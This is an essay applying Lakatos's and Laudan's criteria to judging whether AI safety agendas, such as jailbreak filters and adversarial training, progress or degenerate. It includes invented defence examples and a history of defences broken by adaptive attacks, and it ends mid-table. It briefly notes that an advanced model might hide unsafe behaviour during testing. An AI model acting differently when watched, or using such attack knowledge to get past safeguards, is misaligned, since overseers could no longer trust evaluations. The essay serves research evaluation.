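# Judging whether an alignment research agenda is progressing or degenerating

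## What makes a research programme progressive or degenerating?

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as the people responsible for them intend. Researchers work on it through agendas, which are sustained lines of work, each based on a central idea about how to make AI systems safe. Anyone who funds an agenda, or is about to spend several years on one, needs a way to tell whether it is going nowhere. Output is a poor guide, because a group can keep publishing papers and partial fixes long after it has stopped getting closer to its goal. Failed tests are not much better. Most safety methods have failed some test, but so did Newton's theory of gravitation, which astronomers had good reason to keep for two centuries.

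The question arises in quite different kinds of work. Some researchers try to protect models against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make the model get them wrong. Others try to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce what its safeguards should block. Still others look for scalable oversight methods, which would let judges supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. When a method in any of these areas fails, its designers usually repair it, and an outsider has to judge whether the repair was an advance or a patch.

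Philosophers of science, including Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan, have worked on an older version of this problem, but Imre Lakatos's criteria fit the funder's question most directly. Lakatos called a line of research a research programme. He called a programme progressive if its revisions lead to new discoveries, and degenerating if they only accommodate failures after the fact. Most of the difficulty in applying these criteria is deciding what counts as new.

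### Why a failed test settles so little

Lakatos started from Karl Popper's view that a theory is scientific only if one can specify observations that would prove it wrong, and that scientists should stick with bold theories for as long as they survive attempts to refute them. Lakatos thought that much of the best science would fail this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives Copernicus as an example. If the Earth circles the Sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. Copernicus published in 1543, but astronomers could not detect this shift until 1838, long after they had accepted that the Earth moves.

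This picture of Popper is a little unfair. Duerr and Wolf (2023), in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, point out that Popper treated every refutation as provisional. The crude version is still worth arguing against because it is easy to fall back on when a method fails in public.

There is also a logical reason for patience. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation do not by themselves imply what an astronomer will see tonight. To get a prediction, she has to add assumptions about the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies involved, about how her telescope works, and about the absence of any other influence. If the prediction fails, she can infer that at least one of the laws or assumptions is false, but not which one.

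### The parts of a programme

Lakatos built his account around this freedom to choose what to blame. Every programme has a hard core, the central claims that its members do not give up when a test fails. They instead revise the assumptions surrounding the core, which form its protective belt. For Newtonians, the hard core was the laws of motion and gravitation. Lakatos called the rule against blaming the core the negative heuristic. The core is therefore irrefutable only because researchers have decided to treat it that way, and they can reverse that decision.

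The positive heuristic, a partly worked-out plan for developing the belt, is less familiar and probably more useful for judging a live agenda. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, illustrated it with the order in which Newton worked. Newton began with one point-like planet moving round a fixed, point-like Sun. This contradicted his own third law, by which the planet must also pull on the Sun, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, at first without letting them attract one another, and replaced the points with solid balls. The mathematics of solid balls helped delay publication by more than a decade. He next let the balls spin and wobble, and then added the planets' pull on each other. He began to look anxiously at the observations only at this stage.

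Newton made hardly any of these changes in response to a failed prediction. He must have known that each model was false when he built it, and he had a fair idea of what would replace it. Researchers with a plan of this kind can fail one test after another without much embarrassment, because they expected the failures and know what to try next. Without such a plan, they have to improvise after each failure, and improvised repairs need the most checking.

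### The conditions for progress

Since any single version of a theory will probably fail sooner or later, Lakatos moved the judgement from the single theory to the series. Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, a posthumous volume that reprints his main paper of 1970, considered a sequence of theories T1, T2, T3 and so on, in which researchers get each version from the previous one by adding or reinterpreting assumptions in order to deal with some anomaly. Each version must keep whatever its predecessor got right. Given that, he set two conditions:

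- The series is theoretically progressive if each new version also predicts some novel, hitherto unexpected fact.
- It is empirically progressive if observation confirms some of this extra content.

A progressive series meets both conditions. One that fails either of them is degenerating.

A reader can check for extra content as soon as a revision appears, by working out what the new version forbids that the old one allowed. Confirming that content requires observation, which Lakatos conceded may take an indefinite time. He had already softened the requirement in 1968, when he wrote that content must grow at every step but confirmation need only come "intermittently". He never said how often, and his friend and critic Paul Feyerabend attacked this gap. A reviewer can therefore reject an empty revision at once but can seldom certify a good one. Because a programme is judged by its whole series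 of theories, it can make progress even if every theory in it is eventually refuted.

Novelty depends partly on comparison, since a novel prediction must be one that rival programmes and ordinary background knowledge would not lead anyone to expect. A naturalist who generalises from "this swan is white" to "all swans are white" will find more white swans, but Lakatos gave no credit for that. His favourite example of a novel prediction was the return of Halley's comet. In the transcript of a 1973 broadcast, LSE's *“Science and Pseudoscience” BBC Radio Talk*, he says that Edmond Halley calculated the return to the minute. In fact, Halley expected it around the end of 1758, and Alexis Clairaut's later, more careful calculation still missed the comet's closest approach to the Sun by about a month. The example still works, because the rival views of the time treated comets as divine warnings or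 as bodies travelling in straight lines, and neither gave a date.

At first Lakatos also required that the fact be unknown beforehand. By that rule, Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit would not have counted in his theory's favour, because astronomers had known for decades that the orbit did not fit Newton's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos accepted an amendment from his co-author Elie Zahar, under which a known fact also counts, provided that no rival predicts it and nobody devised the hard core to explain it. The amendment is sensible but hard to apply. Einstein had been trying out earlier drafts of his theory on Mercury since 1913, so even in this textbook case one can argue about whether he devised the theory partly to explain the orbit. An outsider who cannot reconstruct what the designers had in mind is safer with the strict standard, which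 counts a prediction as novel only if it concerns something that nobody already knew and nobody used in building the theory or method.

### Ad hoc revisions

In the simplest sense, a revision is ad hoc if it removes an anomaly without adding anything testable. Lakatos mentions the doctors in Molière's play who explain that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He made the same complaint about Galileo's idea that earthly objects naturally move in circles, which ruled out nothing that existing physics and astronomy had not already ruled out. He also called a revision ad hoc if it made new predictions and all of them failed, as happened with the theory of radiation that Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater put forward in 1924.

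A revision that shrinks the theory is worse than either. Its supporters redefine a term to exclude the troublesome case, which removes the contradiction but also part of what the theory used to claim. But Lakatos did not mind researchers keeping a list of cases their theory could not handle, as long as they still treated those cases as problems.

Programmes that make no empirical predictions can also degenerate. Lakatos seems to have first developed the idea of degeneration for Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. That programme began with the question of how evidence could partly confirm a scientific theory and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Carnap and his followers looked busy because they kept solving sub-problems, but more and more of these were problems they had created while working on the original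 one. Lakatos thought a change of problem was fine if the new problem was more interesting than the old. A funder can check for this drift fairly directly by comparing the problems a group solves now with the one it set out to solve.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomy provides a good test of these ideas because Urbain Le Verrier responded to two anomalies in the same way. The first was in the orbit of Uranus, which William Herschel had discovered in 1781 and which kept straying from the path astronomers computed for it. Working independently, Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge kept the law of gravitation and revised the protective belt, dropping the assumption that no other large body was pulling on Uranus. Each calculated where such a body would have to be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle pointed the Berlin Observatory's telescope at the place Le Verrier had given and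 found Neptune within about one degree of it. The revision preserved Newton's earlier successes and correctly predicted a planet that nobody knew existed.

Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. In 1859 he reported that the point of its orbit nearest the Sun was advancing by about 38 arcseconds a century more than the known planets could explain. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, and the modern figure is 43.) He again proposed unseen matter, either a planet or a group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, said that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. Observers watched for transits that did not happen and searched the sky around the Sun during eclipses, but nobody confirmed that the planet existed. By 1908 they had photographs showing no body large enough to explain Mercury's extra advance. In November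 1915 Einstein derived the unexplained 43 arcseconds from general relativity, without an extra planet.

On paper the two proposals are equally good. Vulcan gave astronomers somewhere to look, so their failure to find it counted against the proposal. A funder in 1860 would have had good reason to pay for the search, arguably better than in 1845, because Le Verrier had since succeeded with the same method. That reason weakened as the searches failed and the explanations became more adjustable. By 1906 Hugo von Seeliger was attributing the anomaly to diffuse dust near the Sun, and he chose the dust's density to fit it.

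Lakatos used to tell his students an invented story about a planet that strays from its predicted orbit. A Newtonian blames a small unseen planet. When telescopes do not show it, he blames a cloud of cosmic dust for hiding it, and when a satellite finds no cloud, he blames the theory behind the satellite's instruments. Lakatos called this an outstanding success in science, on the grounds that each step added something testable and some were eventually confirmed. Without those confirmations, the story would be much closer to that of Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit but never found. The steps look the same in both cases, so classifying a programme requires a record of what happened to its earlier repairs, not just a description of the latest one.

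That record can take decades to build up. Lakatos estimated that astronomers accepted Mercury's orbit as an anomaly eighty-five years before they accepted it as a refutation of Newton. Even the shorter span from Le Verrier's report in 1859 to Einstein's result in 1915 is fifty-six years, longer than most careers.

Cosmologists face a similar choice today. Galaxies rotate as if they contained far more matter than anyone can see. Most physicists explain this by postulating dark matter, which no experiment has yet detected except through its gravity. A minority would instead change the law of gravitation, in a theory called modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND). MOND has predicted several regularities in how galaxies rotate, so it should do well on a simple count of novel facts, but Duerr and Wolf judge it severely ad hoc. They use Samuel Schindler's more recent definition, under which a hypothesis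 is ad hoc if it fits badly with the rest of what scientists know. By that standard, a revision can predict something new and still be suspect. Lakatos's conditions are therefore only one way to state the complaint about patching, but they have the advantage that people can check them without first agreeing on how well a hypothesis fits with other knowledge.

### What a verdict permits

Mercury's orbit counted decisively against Newton's theory only once Einstein had a theory that explained it and also covered what Newton had got right. Lakatos generalised this into a rule that scientists should not eliminate a theory until they have accepted a better one. If he meant this without exception, a funder could never drop a failing agenda until there was a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he may not have meant it so strictly, because he seems to have thought it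 reasonable to give up Marxism, his standard example of degeneration, whether or not there was a rival to replace it. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised country, and when it came in Russia, they explained the discrepancy afterwards.

Lakatos also did not think that researchers had to abandon a programme judged to be degenerating. In the LSE talk, he said they may honestly stay with it and try to turn it round, but honesty requires them to keep the record public. This may be the most useful demand in his account for an outsider, because nobody can apply the other criteria without a public record of predictions and failures.

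A case involving Lakatos himself shows the need for caution. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. Thirteen years later James Flynn documented differences in scores between successive generations that were far too large for heredity to explain, and the environmental programme became the more progressive of the two.

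### Programmes that nobody can yet judge

Urbach had data to argue about, but in some fields researchers cannot yet gather the decisive data, so a lack of confirmed predictions is weak evidence about the quality of the ideas. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposed a third category for these cases, the stagnant programme, which nobody can yet judge to be progressive or degenerating. Stagnation is not a halfway point between progress and decline, because both of those require evidence that moves in some direction, and a stagnant programme has none.

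Branahl sets four criteria, and a programme has to meet all of them. First, its researchers must have come to see the lack of confirmation as a problem rather than an ordinary delay. He gives no number of years because the normal wait differs between disciplines. Second, no rival can be getting results on the same questions, because standing still while a rival advances is a form of degeneration. Third, the obstacle must be what he calls a benign epistemic limit, something outside the researchers' control such as the reach of their instruments or the cost of an experiment. Wrong predictions, faulty methods, badly posed problems and the completion of a field's work do not qualify. Fourth, the questions must still matter enough for people to go on, which he judges by continued funding, social support and a new generation of active researchers.

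His main example is the search for particles beyond the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics. Present colliders reach energies of roughly 10⁴ GeV, and the next large one might reach 10⁵ GeV in about forty years. Some of the proposed particles would show up directly only near 10¹⁵ GeV. Branahl limits the excuse to the part of the programme that is out of reach. Many versions of supersymmetry, a popular extension of the Standard Model, made predictions that existing accelerators could test. Experiments have excluded those versions, and he counts them as degenerating.

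This scheme depends mostly on the requirement of an outside limit on evidence, because the other criteria are soft. Funding and young recruits show that a field is popular, but a degenerating field can be popular for quite a while. The researchers' own sense that something is wrong is hard for an outsider to measure, and they have an obvious interest in calling their programme stagnant rather than degenerating. A limit on evidence is easier to check, because researchers who claim one should be able to name the experiment they cannot run and say what prevents it. In safety work, a group developing a method for overseeing AI systems far beyond today's might be able to do this, if the decisive test needs a system that nobody has built. A group whose defence fails whenever someone attacks it cannot claim such a limit, because the evidence is available and unfavourable.

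Branahl draws two practical conclusions that are somewhat in tension. He presents the diagnosis as a reason for researchers to carry on, since it implies that their methods are sound and that the obstacle lies elsewhere. But in a note on the proposed collider, which would cost about 20 billion dollars, he suggests that funders "watch and wait" until the field shows signs of movement. The two conclusions are compatible in particle physics, where employing theorists costs much less than building the collider. They give a funder much less guidance in fields where the main cost is salaries and computing time for the continuing work.

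## Can criteria made for scientific theories be applied to AI safety work?

Lakatos developed his criteria for theories about things like planets, light and atoms. A safety agenda usually produces something for people to use, such as a training method or a filter, and a filter is neither true nor false. Attackers also study the filter and change their approach, whereas Mercury's orbit did not change in response to what Le Verrier published about it. Developers also keep replacing the models that the filter protects. These differences make Lakatos's test harder to apply, but it still applies, because anyone who offers a filter also claims that it will do something, and that claim can turn out to be false.

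### Translating the terms

In adversarial training, for example, developers attack their own model and then train it on the attacks. The hard core of this agenda is the claim that training on attacks makes a model more resistant to unseen ones. Like Newton's laws, this claim doesn't predict any particular test result by itself. To predict one, researchers have to add a threat model, which is their set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. They also need a test set, a training recipe and a scoring rule, such as the attack success rate (the share of attempts that work). These choices form the protective belt, because researchers can blame any of them for a bad result and keep the core.

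| Lakatos's term | Newtonian astronomy | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Hard core | The laws of motion and gravitation | Training on attacks yields resistance to unseen attacks |
| Protective belt | Masses, positions, instruments, the absence of other bodies | Threat model, test set, scoring rule, training recipe |
| Novel prediction | An unknown planet at a stated place | Success under conditions that nobody used in building the method |
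| Revision that adds content | An unseen planet to explain the orbit of Uranus | A new recipe that should also work against other attacks or on other models |
| Revision that removes content | Redefining "planet" to leave out Uranus (nobody tried this) | Dropping the successful attack from the threat model |

The positive heuristic, the plan for developing the belt, also applies to safety work, where it might mean moving from weak attackers to strong ones, or from small models to large ones. *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (2009), which applies Lakatos and Kuhn to another field that is short of data, describes a progressive programme as one where theoretical advances suggest new experiments. A defence group does well by this standard if its members can use their own account of the method to work out which attack to try next. If outsiders have to supply every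 informative attack, the theory is lagging behind the evidence.

A degenerating research agenda can still produce useful products. For example, a patch against one known attack may protect people now even if nobody learns anything from it about the next attack. An engineer can be right to install that patch even if a funder is right not to count it as progress.

### Evidence that nobody used

Philosophers call evidence use-novel for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the idea to Zahar's 1973 paper. Zahar defined a fact as novel if it lay outside the problem the theorist was working on, but his own example, Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit, fitted the definition of use-novelty, which Gardner later distinguished and named.

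John Worrall, who developed the idea from the 1970s onwards, explained why it matters whether a result was used to build a theory. A theory typically has a core and some quantities that the core leaves open. The wave theory of light, for example, does not fix the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can compute it from the bright and dark fringes that this light produces after passing through two slits. The fringes then fit the theory, but they support the version with that wavelength filled in only if there is already independent evidence that light is a wave. If physicists then use that wavelength to correctly predict what happens with one slit, the new result supports the core as well.

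A filter's threshold is an adjustable quantity of the same sort. If developers set it so that the filter blocks 95% of a list of known attacks, that figure reflects how they chose the threshold and gives a buyer no reason to think that filters of this kind stop attacks in general. A good result on attacks from other sources, at the same threshold, would give her a reason to think so.

Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's intentions have no bearing on how well the evidence supports a theory. Worrall's account largely avoids this objection, because he asks whether constructing the theory required the evidence, whatever the theorist intended. That is easier to settle in machine learning than in Einstein's case, since training sets and tuning runs leave records. But the records can mislead when a group uses a test to choose among variants of a defence, even if it trained none of them on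 that test. If the group tries twenty worthless variants, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

John Maynard Keynes raised an older and more basic objection. He called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that a hypothesis gains nothing from coming before the evidence, and that successful predictions impress people only because whoever made them usually had other good reasons for the hypothesis. A thought experiment by Patrick Maher suggests why funders should care about prediction anyway. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down the same hundred results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person, because the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is so small (about 1 in 6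 × 10²⁹) that she presumably has a reliable method. Funders pay for a method of producing defences more than for any single defence, so they need evidence about the method.

An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, supplies evidence of this kind. The defence's designers cannot have tuned it to an attack that did not yet exist, though they may have tuned it to a very similar one. An adaptive attack can also be what Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, one that a claim would be unlikely to pass if it were false. A fixed list of old attacks is a mild test, because a defence can block everything on the list and little else. An attacker who knows the defence will look for weaknesses, and will probably find one if the claim of resistance is false.

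That "probably" depends on the attacker's skill, time and computing power. Surviving one afternoon of attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. Once the designers have trained on an attack, blocking it is no longer a novel success, and someone has to devise another.

### What opponents and new models change

Galle confirmed the prediction of Neptune in one night because it was a prediction that something existed. Designers of a defence predict that no attack will break it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) lists this as one of two differences from mainstream AI research, where most researchers show what a system can do rather than what it can't be made to do. The other is that alignment researchers have to limit the worst outcomes rather than improve average performance. A single successful attack can refute the claim that a defence works, but no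 number of failed attacks can establish it. Confirmation in Lakatos's sense is therefore always partial for such claims, and its weight depends on how hard people tried to break the defence.

Navaie also warns that an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so passing could itself be a sign of trouble. Lakatos's criteria don't help with this problem, which astronomers never faced because planets don't behave differently when observed.

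Human opponents cause less difficulty. When an attacker finds a hole in a defence, the hole was usually there on the day of release, just as Mercury's orbit was anomalous before Le Verrier measured it. Attackers expose failures sooner, but a failure means the same thing however soon it is found. Attackers' resources also grow, and one with ten times the computing power may break a defence that met its original claim. Researchers who claim resistance should therefore state how much attacker effort the claim covers, and a confirmation should count only up to that level.

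New models, though a nuisance for designers, make their methods easier to judge. If a method developed on one model works on the next without a redesign, it has succeeded under conditions that nobody used to develop it. When the method is a defence against attacks, the new model also has to be tested without it, because that model may resist more attacks on its own. If the designers have to rebuild the method for every release, each success looks more like Seeliger's explanation of Mercury's orbit, which relied on dust whose density he chose to fit that orbit.

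Published papers may often lack the evidence for such judgements. In a pilot study, Navaie scored ten alignment papers, four of which reported worst-case or adversarial results. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie scored the papers alone and only one was about robustness, so the pilot provides little evidence about any particular subfield. Still, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of independent checking extends only to 28%, which suggests that the practice is not common.

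### An invented example

Suppose two groups each offer a defence for the same chatbot, one called Alder and the other Birch. The figures in this example are invented. Both groups claim their defence resists attackers who can send unlimited messages, and both test it on a public list of 400 attacks that they had during development. Without a defence, 60% of the attacks on the list work. With either defence, 5% work, so a buyer can't choose between them from the published results. An outside team then studies each defence and spends equal time designing 200 new attacks against each. Without a defence, 60% of the attacks in each new set also work.

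| Test (invented figures) | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Public list of 400 attacks | 20 succeed (5%) | 20 succeed (5%) |
| 200 new attacks designed against the defence | 18 succeed (9%) | 80 succeed (40%) |
| Result reported after revision | 14 of 200 fresh attacks on another chatbot succeed (7%) | 3 of the 60 attacks still within the threat model succeed (5%) |

Most of Birch's early success evidently came from fitting the list. The Alder group then traces its failures to a common cause and changes its training recipe. Before any further test, it announces that the new version will also keep the rate below 10% on a different chatbot, and the outside team finds a rate of 7%. The Birch group notices that most of the successful attacks took several messages, so it restricts its threat model to attackers who can send only one. Of the 200 attacks, 60 used a single message and three of those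 worked, so the group can report 5% again.

Birch's revision predicts nothing new, because the old claim already ruled out everything that the new one does. A buyer who looks only at the latest figures will still prefer Birch, but the group chose the restriction after seeing which attacks got through, so the 5% attack success rate is not use-novel. That rate also comes from only sixty attacks, and three successes in sixty are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 14%. Of the 140 attacks that the group excluded, 77 (55%) worked, which is hardly better than having no defence.

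Narrowing a threat model can be legitimate. If the chatbot really accepts only one message from each user, the Birch group has learned where its defence works, and a buyer might sensibly want it. The group should then say openly that the broader claim failed, keep longer conversations on its list of unsolved problems, and test the narrower claim on new attacks.

### Laudan's tally of problems

Larry Laudan thought scientists should care about how many problems a theory solves, whether or not the solutions came as a surprise. He evaluated research traditions, which are broader than single theories. Noretta Koertge, one of his critics, summarizes his view in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*. A tradition gains credit for the problems it solves and loses credit for anomalies and conceptual difficulties. Laudan (1981) explains in *The Philosophy of Progress* that the solved problems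 are facts people have already observed, and Lakatos would give no credit for many of these.

The two accounts can lead to different judgments of a team that patches diligently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten known kinds of attack work on a chatbot at the start of a year. By December the developers have trained it on examples of each and stopped eight, while attackers have found five new kinds. That leaves eight problems solved and seven outstanding. If every problem has equal weight, this is a large improvement by Laudan's method. But the agenda is degenerating by Lakatos's criteria if each patch followed an attack and none helped against the new kinds.

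Suppose that in the following year the developers stop five more kinds and attackers find nine, leaving thirteen solved and eleven outstanding. Solved minus outstanding has gone from −10 to 1 to 2, so it rose by eleven points in the first year but only one in the second. A funder who asked only how many problems had been solved would miss this slowdown. Godfrey-Smith (2020) compares questions of this kind to the difference between distance, speed and acceleration: how many problems a programme has solved, how quickly it is solving them, and whether it is getting faster.

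Whether the tally or Lakatos's verdict is the better guide depends on how attackers behave. If most of them reuse published attacks, the patches protect users roughly as much as the tally suggests. If they look for whatever still works, the thirteen solved problems hardly matter, because an attacker needs only one of the eleven that remain. Laudan also allowed a new theory to lose some of its predecessor's successes, provided that it solved more problems or more important ones overall. That seems reasonable in physics but is dangerous in a defence, where a revision that reopens an old vulnerability may leave users worse off no matter how many others it fixes.

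The tally is also easy to manipulate. Laudan admitted that his account still needed clear rules for telling one problem from another and for weighing their importance. Without such rules, a developer who blocks thirty wordings of one attack can count them as thirty solved problems.

One of Laudan's arguments against Lakatos is weaker when applied to safety work than to physics. Laudan pointed out that any theory has infinitely many consequences, so nobody can say which of two theories has more content unless one entails everything the other does. Real rival theories are rarely related in this way, but successive threat models often are. For example, a claim that a system resists attackers who send any number of messages entails that it resists attackers who send only one. If a revision narrows the first claim to the second, an outsider can see that it has lost content, and this is the kind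 of revision that most needs checking.

Laudan's most useful idea for a funder is probably his distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. He thought sixteenth-century astronomers had good reason to work on Copernicus's theory but not yet to believe it. Similarly, a funder can reasonably support a young agenda that is solving problems quickly, while a company relying on the resulting defence should ask how many problems remain. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* proposes a more ambitious test for pursuit, which is whether an agenda seems likely to lead to better lines of research. The post concedes that people may not be able to answer this accurately.

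### Does alignment have a paradigm to judge?

A follower of Kuhn might object that alignment researchers share no standard for anyone to apply. In Kuhn's account, scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, which includes problems, tools and model solutions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change* explains that researchers cannot compare their theories point by point if they disagree about which problems matter and what would count as solving them. Alignment researchers often describe their field as pre-paradigmatic. According to *Disagreements about Alignment*, their disagreements might last because rival agendas can differ mainly in what they predict about systems more capable than any that researchers can test. Optimists expect results on weaker systems to carry over to these more capable ones, while the most pessimistic researchers expect to learn nothing from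 those results.

Lakatos disagreed with Kuhn about how much consensus science needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that rival programmes typically compete throughout the history of science. If so, an outsider can judge one programme without waiting for rival groups to agree on a paradigm, by comparing what a group said its next version would do with what that version did. Kuhn was not so far from this view, since he listed predictions of entirely unsuspected phenomena among the reasons that lead scientists to adopt a new paradigm.

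This reply is weaker when a funder has to choose between agendas with different aims. It also cannot settle the dispute between optimists and pessimists. If success on present models is no evidence about far more capable ones, an agenda can have an excellent record and still leave the most important question open. The agenda would be stagnant on that question, in Branahl's sense, while being progressive on the problems researchers can test.

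"Pre-paradigmatic" may also fit some parts of the field better than others. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how neural networks produce their outputs by studying their internal parts. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that this work already has a paradigm, has been through two waves and has recently entered a crisis. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* takes the opposite view and describes a thought experiment in which researchers apply similar techniques to a microprocessor, which engineers fully understand, and fail to recover its structure. Both sides could still agree on whether a particular prediction came true.

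### Two earlier applications

*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) compares Lakatos's research programmes with types of machine learning model, such as neural networks and decision trees. When a neural network fails at a task, researchers committed to neural networks adjust the settings or blame a shortage of data or computing power rather than give up the approach, much as Newtonians revised auxiliary hypotheses to protect their core theory. Dotan and Milli thought the match imperfect, because a type of model does not consist of hypotheses. A safety agenda is easier to fit into Lakatos's scheme, but it cannot be classified unless its members state the claim behind their method.

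Dotan and Milli also argue that a type of model, once it becomes popular, changes the standards by which people judge it, which is more troubling for anyone who relies on benchmarks. They trace the rise of neural networks partly to a success in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to classify photographs. Afterwards researchers moved to neural networks, and also to evaluations with plenty of data and computing power, where neural networks do best. The 2012 success was less circular, because it was a surprise result on a test that had been in use since 2010, before neural networks dominated the field. Safety researchers can also end up choosing benchmarks that suit their methods, so early results on other people's tests deserve more weight than later results on their own.

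In the other case, researchers judged their own programme. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) assessed the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain and found the programme "highly progressive". Adversarial examples fool these networks but not people. Doerig and colleagues treat this failure as a clue that the networks lack some mechanism that makes human vision more robust, whereas a strict Popperian might say it refutes the networks as models of human vision.

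Lakatos would let researchers call a failure a signpost provisionally, but the description is justified only if they follow it to a mechanism that then explains something new. The hard core is a bigger problem. Doerig and colleagues put neural networks at the centre of the programme as a "computational language" for expressing theories about the brain. Researchers might stop using a language because they find it unproductive, but no experiment can contradict it. The claim that training on attacks yields resistance to unseen attacks is much more open to refutation, and outsiders can hold its supporters to it.

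## Why did defences against adversarial examples keep failing?

Research on adversarial examples has the longest public record of such claims and of outsiders testing them. In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues at Google and several other institutions reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that barely visible changes to a picture could make an image classifier fail. They found these changes by searching for whatever raised the network's error most. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one network. Other researchers soon proposed defences, most of which failed quickly.

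### The formal problem

Write x for an image, y for its correct class and F(x) for the class that the network picks. The network gets the image right, so F(x) = y. An attacker then looks for a change δ such that

F(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The second condition means that no colour value in the image changes by more than ε. In the standard case, ε is 8/255 and the images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, so the attacker can raise or lower each by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Most papers also assume that the attacker knows everything about the network and its defence.

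*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can measure this directly on a large network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and moving each by a whole number from −8 to 8 gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ combinations. Researchers instead run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. That share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors.

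### Adversarial training and certified defences

Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They treated it as a contest between an attacker and a trainer:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights and L for its error on one image. The attacker picks the change to the image that makes the error largest, and the trainer picks the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case error. Nobody can find the exact maximum, so each training step uses an attack to approximate it. If that attack misses the worst changes, the network doesn't learn to resist them.

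A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. In randomized smoothing, developers add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and take the most common answer. A small change to the image hardly affects the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows exactly how large a change a given majority can withstand. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p, no change of Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, that length is about 0.64. On ImageNet, the paper certifies 49% accuracy against changes shorter than 0.5. Such changes are small, since a length of 0.5 spread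 evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values of a typical ImageNet input moves each value by about a third of one step out of 255.

### Three rounds of retesting

Most defences of the period relied on some other mechanism, and their designers reported that known attacks failed against it. By 2017 so many attempts to classify altered images correctly had failed that some researchers had turned to detecting and rejecting the images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade any of the ten. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

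Six of the ten also did much worse than their designers believed against an attacker who did not know about the detector. One had caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary images. Another detector relied on a quirk of its test data, the MNIST set of handwritten digits. The pixels around the edge of these images are nearly always exactly zero, and typical attacks raised them slightly. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between altered and ordinary images.

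Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, next examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference. All nine claimed to resist a fully informed attacker but offered no proof. Seven made the attacker's search harder without removing the weakness, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. They could not lower the claimed accuracy of the other two, both forms of adversarial training, though one had claimed only about 16% at half the usual ε.

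Designers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether this had made the results trustworthy. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and found that all were substantially weaker than claimed. The designers of twelve confirmed the findings, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

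Some of the results from 2018 and 2020 are directly comparable. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10, with ε at or very near 8/255.

| Defence | Retested by | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy after retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
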